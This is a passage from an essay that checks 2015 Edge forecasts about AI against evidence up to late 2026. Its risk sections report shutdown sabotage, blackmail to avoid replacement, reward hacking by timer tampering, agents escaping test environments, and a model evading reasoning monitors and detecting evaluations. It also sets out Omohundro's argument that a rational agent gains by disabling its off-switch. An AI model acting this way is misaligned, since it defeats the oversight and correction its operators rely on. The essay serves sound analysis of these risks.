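His evidence for the forecast was much worse than the forecast itself. His Edge essay cited a McKinsey prediction that these technologies would create more than $50 trillion of economic value by 2025, but didn't name the report. The most likely source is the McKinsey Global Institute's *Disruptive technologies* (2013), which estimated the possible benefits for 2025 alone. These were $5.2 to $6.7 trillion for automating knowledge work, $1.7 to $4.5 trillion for advanced robots and $0.2 to $1.9 trillion for self-driving vehicles, or $7.1 to $13.1 trillion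 in all. If those benefits had grown steadily from nothing over ten years, they would have totaled between $35 and $65 trillion, so the $50 trillion is probably a sum over the decade.

Nobody can check McKinsey's estimate exactly, because it covered potential benefits, including some that users don't pay for. But one of the leading AI companies was taking in $1.4 billion a quarter in 2025, so it seems unlikely that the benefits had reached trillions of dollars a year.

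### Who lost their jobs?

The curator Hans Ulrich Obrist wrote that machines would soon do many jobs better and more cheaply than humans, and he worried that "job-hogging machines" would make many people obsolete. Gregory Benford was less worried, because software had already replaced plenty of secretaries, middle managers and route planners, and "mostly they move on to something else".

So far the national figures look more like Benford's account. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, against 5.7% when the essays appeared. Hiring had stalled, though, and payrolls shrank slightly, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a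 month, whereas US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

The layoff count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech.

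A low unemployment rate also doesn't show how people fared after losing their jobs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their firms were in trouble had lasting earnings losses of about 25%. Most had moved on to other work, as Benford expects people to do, but it paid less. His claim has held for the economy as a whole, but it remains unproven for the displaced workers he was describing.

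Programming is the best place to test Obrist's forecast, since AI does so much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers who know their employer is counting code changes can split their work into smaller ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Evidently people still have to decide what to build, check it and find users for it. Machines have taken over many tasks but far fewer whole jobs, so Obrist's forecast has partly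 come true.

Vouloumanos predicted that machines would take over drudgery first, meaning cooking, grocery shopping and above all house cleaning. Later, if they became capable of sophisticated human thinking, they might program our apps, do much of our work and perhaps even create our art. The order has been almost the reverse. AI writes software and makes pictures, while most households still do their own cooking and cleaning. The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that many adult intellectual tasks are easier for machines than the perception and movement of a small child.

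The writer Sam Harris argued that no law of economics guarantees that people will find jobs whatever technology comes along. If somebody built a perfect labour-saving machine under the present political order, he wrote, a few people would become unimaginably rich and the rest would be "free to starve". Benford's evidence is that displaced workers found other work in the past, when there was always work that machines couldn't do. Harris was writing about a machine that leaves no such work. Nobody has built that machine, so the 2026 figures can't settle the disagreement, and Harris's forecast is still open.

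### Self-driving cars

Pinker expected "fantastic gains in safety, leisure, and environment-friendliness" from self-driving cars. Michael Vassar imagined that they would become so normal, and road casualties so rare, that human driving would probably be illegal.

The early safety results are very good. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). That is enough driving to judge injuries but not deaths, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million.

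Driverless cars still make mistakes that few sober drivers would make. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

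Pinker's hope has partly come true. Driverless cars have improved safety where they run, but they cover a tiny share of the roughly three trillion miles driven in the United States each year. Driving is also the only field where his remark about slow progress holds up reasonably well.

### Machines that break the law

The security expert Bruce Schneier opened his Edge essay with a bot that two Swiss artists had programmed to spend $100 a week on random goods from an anonymous online black market. It bought jeans and trainers, but also ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. Schneier predicted that machines would keep breaking the law however carefully people programmed them, and that "this, in turn, will break our legal system". He argued that the law relies mainly on punishing people afterwards to deter others, and that this would not work on machines because they feel no shame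 and are unaffected by fines or prison.

Swiss prosecutors seized the bot in January 2015, gave it back a few months later and did not charge the artists.

A better test came in September 2025, when police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. That seemed to support Schneier, but California had already passed a law to deal with such cases. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the car's manufacturer, which must report it to the state's motor vehicle department. Another California law, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Like the freeway ban, both laws target the company, which fines and permits can influence, rather than the machine.

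In a harder case, Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, this would be an ordinary gap in the law that legislators could fill.

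Schneier's forecast has been partly borne out. Machines do break the law, but the legal system has not broken down. His argument depended on the link between a machine and the people behind it becoming "more tenuous". So far that hasn't happened, because a large company with a known address is responsible for each of these systems. A court would have nobody to fine if an agent ran on stolen computers and used a model that anyone can download.

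## Which arguments about the danger of AI have held up?

A court can fine a company for losing control of an AI system, but the fine helps only if the company could have kept control. The Edge contributors disagreed sharply about whether it could. Steven Pinker called fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy" and thought the scenario was more like the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project. The comparison was awkward, because the bug did little harm partly thanks to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies and governments spent fixing it. However, countries that spent much less also had few failures.

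### Would a machine have a reason to resist?

Pinker asked why an intelligent system would want to disable its safeguards. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. Some people crave power because natural selection shaped humans that way, and he thought that writers who imagined robots deposing their masters were projecting this psychology onto machines.

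Others were just as reassuring. The AI researcher Roger Schank (2015), in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, wrote that there was nothing "we can produce that anyone should be frightened of". He thought people would use a walking, talking machine as a household servant and would have no reason to make it able to form a union. Nicholas Carr, a technology writer who posted his answer on his blog, Rough Type, expected thinking machines to keep doing "the bidding of their human programmers".

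Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the most worried contributors, agreed with Pinker that goals are separate from intelligence. He took the point from David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers move from claims about how the world is to claims about how it ought to be without justifying the step. A mind could understand the universe perfectly and still prefer turning it into paperclips to filling it with happy people, because knowing the facts doesn't determine what it prefers. Pinker inferred that an intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone, while Yudkowsky inferred that it needn't want anything good. Both inferences are sound, so the dispute is about which goals machines will have and what those goals will lead them to do.

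Omohundro replied that their particular goals hardly matter here. He started from the economist's "rational agent", a system that picks the action most likely to achieve its goal. Suppose such a system has an errand with a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, if it leaves the switch alone, and 90% if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch is therefore the better choice unless the goal itself penalises it, even though the errand has nothing to do with survival. The same reasoning favours getting more computing power, more money and extra copies of itself, since these help with almost any errand. Omohundro called such subgoals "rational drives" and expected systems to pursue them in harmful ways unless designers built in human values.

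That answers Pinker's question without any primate psychology, but it assumes that the system plans far enough ahead to consider the switch and prioritizes finishing its task over what its operators want. Alexander Wissner-Gross, whose essay MIRI excerpted, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He argued that intelligent machines will try to keep their options open, and that destructive acts are unintelligent because they are hard to reverse. But a shutdown can also be hard to reverse, so the same reasoning gives a machine some motive to avoid one.

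John Tooby also made fun of "primate dominance dramas", but his reassurance covered only AIs like those of 2015, which he considered harmless because they had hardly any motivation and could take few actions. He wrote that turning them into motivated systems able to act "would be insane". AI companies are now doing at least part of that by building agents.

Laboratory tests have since given Omohundro's argument some support. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The sabotage stopped when two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reworded the instructions to make clear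 that the shutdown took priority over the maths. The most likely explanation is that o3 had learned to finish tasks and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. This is a small-scale example of the mechanism Omohundro described, though clearer instructions were enough to prevent it.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, reports tests that put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The setup was artificial, since the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. But Pinker had asked why a system would want to protect itself, and in these tests models from several companies acted to protect themselves without being told to.

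### Is ordinary engineering care enough?

Pinker thought it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went. He argued that they would need only the common sense that goes into table saws and space heaters, and would have plenty of time to learn from each version, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Gregory Benford trusted in field trials and the "steely glare" of sceptical inspectors. He admitted that some self-modifying sabotage software might get past them, but expected defensive programs to evolve faster. The geographer Laurence Smith had "no doubt that we would somehow manage to pull the plug" if all else failed, though he added that people might then have to relearn the basics of food, water and shelter.

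Yudkowsky objected that testing a weak system may reveal little about a strong one. Suppose engineers show an AI examples of happy, smiling people and label them as good outcomes. It might learn to value either happiness or smiles. While it is weak, both goals would lead it to do things that cheer people up, so tests wouldn't show which one it had learned. The difference would appear only when the system was powerful enough to make smiles some other way, and Yudkowsky imagined it covering the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. He wrote that we get "what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted", and that we may have to get it right the first time.

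Stuart Russell shared the worry but was more hopeful. He pointed out in his Edge essay that a machine can be very good at making decisions and still make bad ones, because it may be pursuing a bad goal. He proposed that machines learn what people value by watching them. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, without wanting coffee itself. He also suggested making machines uncertain about human values and averse to risk, so that they would ask before doing anything serious. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, thought recent work had shown that the control problem was harder than people had supposed, but said it might still have an easy solution.

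Russell's hope that machines could learn values from the written record has partly come true. A chatbot can usually tell you what most people would think of an action, but it doesn't always act on that knowledge. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The model o3 sometimes tampered with the clock that measured a program's speed when it was asked to make the program run faster. After another such trick, METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time.

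This supports Yudkowsky's point about getting what we programmed, but it weakens his claim that nobody could test solutions yet because AI was not smart enough to show most of the problems he foresaw. Researchers can now watch some of these failures in systems too weak to do great damage and try to fix them, much as Pinker predicted.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports both sides. The company shelved the planned October 2026 release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The inspectors caught the problem, as Benford said they would. But the model had reportedly become more deceptive and worse at staying within authorised tasks, despite OpenAI's years of experience in training models not to behave that way.

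Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Inspection works only if a machine behaves the same when nobody is inspecting it. Pinker's own example, the automobile, did not always meet this condition. Within months of his essay, American regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over, though in that case engineers had deliberately programmed them to do so.

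Containment has also failed, most clearly when the agents at Anthropic and OpenAI escaped and hacked other systems. It's hard to say they were doing their programmers' bidding, so these events contradict Carr on that point.

The best evidence for Pinker's side comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising somebody else is a very different task from facing the temptation yourself. Training on documents about the company's principles, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases closely resembling the test improved the models' results on that test but not on separate audits. So some training does carry over to new situations, which Yudkowsky feared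 it might not do. How far it carries over is less clear. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

On this evidence, Pinker was right that engineers would build safeguards and learn from failures. He was wrong that the common sense we apply to table saws would be enough, because AI systems, unlike table saws, can behave differently when they are being inspected. Yudkowsky's claim about a much smarter system is still open because nobody has built one.

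Aguirre, who gave low odds of AGI arriving soon, predicted that early AGI would be "insane". He argued that ages of evolution had made human minds relatively stable, whereas researchers would cobble the first AGIs together from opaque parts that barely worked with each other. He thought the chance of such a system doing just what we wanted was "quite small". His forecast can't be judged until AGI arrives. If today's models are a preview, "unreliable" describes them better than "insane". They are opaque, but they are less of a patchwork than he expected, and they do what people ask most of the time.

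Pinker also considered whether a malicious person could use AI to cause a disaster. He thought it unlikely because an evil genius would have to recruit and manage perfectly loyal, competent conspirators. AI agents weaken that argument. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, but the group needed fewer people to carry them out.

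### Could AI improve itself out of control?

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, objected to comparing an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which suggests that putting enough AI in one place would be sufficient to start one. He argued that an intelligence explosion would require a very specific kind of system, one that repeats four steps.

| Dietterich's step | Position in December 2026 |
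|---|---|
| Run experiments on the world | Agents routinely run experiments on computers, but physical laboratories still depend heavily on people |
| Find new shortcuts that make hard problems cheaper to solve | AI has found some |
| Design and build new algorithms and computing devices | AI writes most of the code at the leading companies |
| Give the results autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the cycle | Agents start other agents, but people decide which models to train and on what computers |

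For the second step, Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI has published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps than most experts thought possible. This is the kind of shortcut Dietterich meant. The third step has plainly changed since 2015, when Dietterich wrote that virtually no AI systems were working on designing algorithms or computing devices.

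Dietterich considered only the fourth step dangerous and thought it was the one to control. He wrote that this would be easy in practice because engineers limit the resources of new systems every day. The agents that broke out of their test environments are evidence that it is not easy. He also dismissed as science fiction the idea that a "devious" system could talk people into giving it more resources. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Dietterich's advice not to grant autonomy to systems "that we do not understand and that we cannot control" has held up better than his confidence that it would be easy to follow.

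METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the best available measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic has since announced that it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

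An explosion would require AI development to keep speeding up, not just to double in speed once. Suppose each generation of AI takes twelve months to build the next. If AI's help halves the wait once, new generations arrive at a steady rate of one every six months from then on. If every generation halves the wait again, the intervals are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, which add up to no more than 24 months however many generations there are. That would be an explosion, at least until a shortage of chips or the time needed for experiments slowed it. METR's estimate shows that the wait has shortened, but not whether it will keep shortening.

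The reasons for ruling out runaway AI look weaker than they did in 2015, however. Brooks wrote that fears of it were "not even remotely well grounded", and compared them to seeing better petrol engines and expecting warp drive. Unlike petrol engines, though, AI systems help to design their successors. His judgement may have been fair in 2015, but it isn't now. Neil Gershenfeld, in one of the essays that MIRI excerpted, argued that technologies grow exponentially until limits set in, when "the extreme hopes and fears disappear", and that AI was already going through this. Nearly twelve years later, progress is still speeding up, so he was wrong about the timing, though perhaps not about the general rule.

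Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, gave a reason for calm that has held up better. He thought that people who talked of an intelligence explosion "fetishized" intelligence. He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either. He was probably right about the Middle East, but an AI could become dangerous without solving every problem, and more intelligence evidently helps with writing better AI software.

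### Trusting machines that nobody understands

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, and Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist, thought people should first worry that they had built machines they did not understand, "perhaps for the first time ever". Programmers know each step, but the behaviour comes out of billions of steps. Their example was an algorithm that has learned from millions of small consumer loans and now decides who gets one. Nobody has a good answer when a rejected applicant asks what to change before applying again, or when an executive asks whether the system that works in Britain will work in Brazil. The algorithm is reliable only within a "comfort zone" whose edges are hard to find, so the danger is that people will put it in charge of decisions beyond its intelligence.

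Carr cited a case where this had already happened. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software with a hidden bug. The software made more than four million deals in the 45 minutes programmers took to diagnose and fix the bug, and it nearly bankrupted the firm.

The warning has held up. Large language models can handle a far wider range of cases than the loan algorithm, but it is no easier to tell when a case falls outside that range, and several leading models guess when they lack the information to answer. Since 2023, judges in many countries have caught lawyers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers got into trouble because they trusted confidently worded answers, not because a machine had plans of its own.

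Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, have made real but partial progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. The researchers reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Despite this progress, nobody can yet inspect a leading model and certify that its goals are safe.

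Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledged the larger danger, writing that we might "eventually have to worry about all-powerful machine intelligence". That danger overlaps with the problem they put first more than this order suggests, since a company that can't tell why a model refuses a loan can't easily tell why the model behaves well in a test either.

### Has Pinker changed his mind?

On 18 November 2026 a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which criticises Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, and declares that the company "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the company's safety branding before its shares go on sale. The signatories include Pinker, Dietterich, Aguirre and Marcus, as well as Max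 Tegmark, who warned in 2015 that people might lose control of machines smarter than themselves.

Pinker may have signed the statement without coming round to Tegmark's view. The statement attributes the warning about AI escaping human control to Anthropic and accuses the company of not acting on it. Someone who thinks the warning is overblown can still object to the hypocrisy. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signers include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Two months earlier, Marcus had argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the risks of AI were real but that talk of the end of the world was making things worse.

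Pinker has become more critical of at least one AI company, but his own writing from the same weeks shows that he has not changed his mind about extinction. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most of the "doomer" scenarios are preposterous. Five days after the statement came out, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) ridiculed a scenario called "AI 2027", in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

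The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of that scenario, has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity as between one in five and one in three. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, but that doesn't refute "AI 2027" or Alexander's forecast, because his forecast is about machines more capable than any that exist. If humanity still exists in 2031, "AI 2027" will have been wrong about the date, but Alexander's odds won't have been refuted, because they have no deadline.
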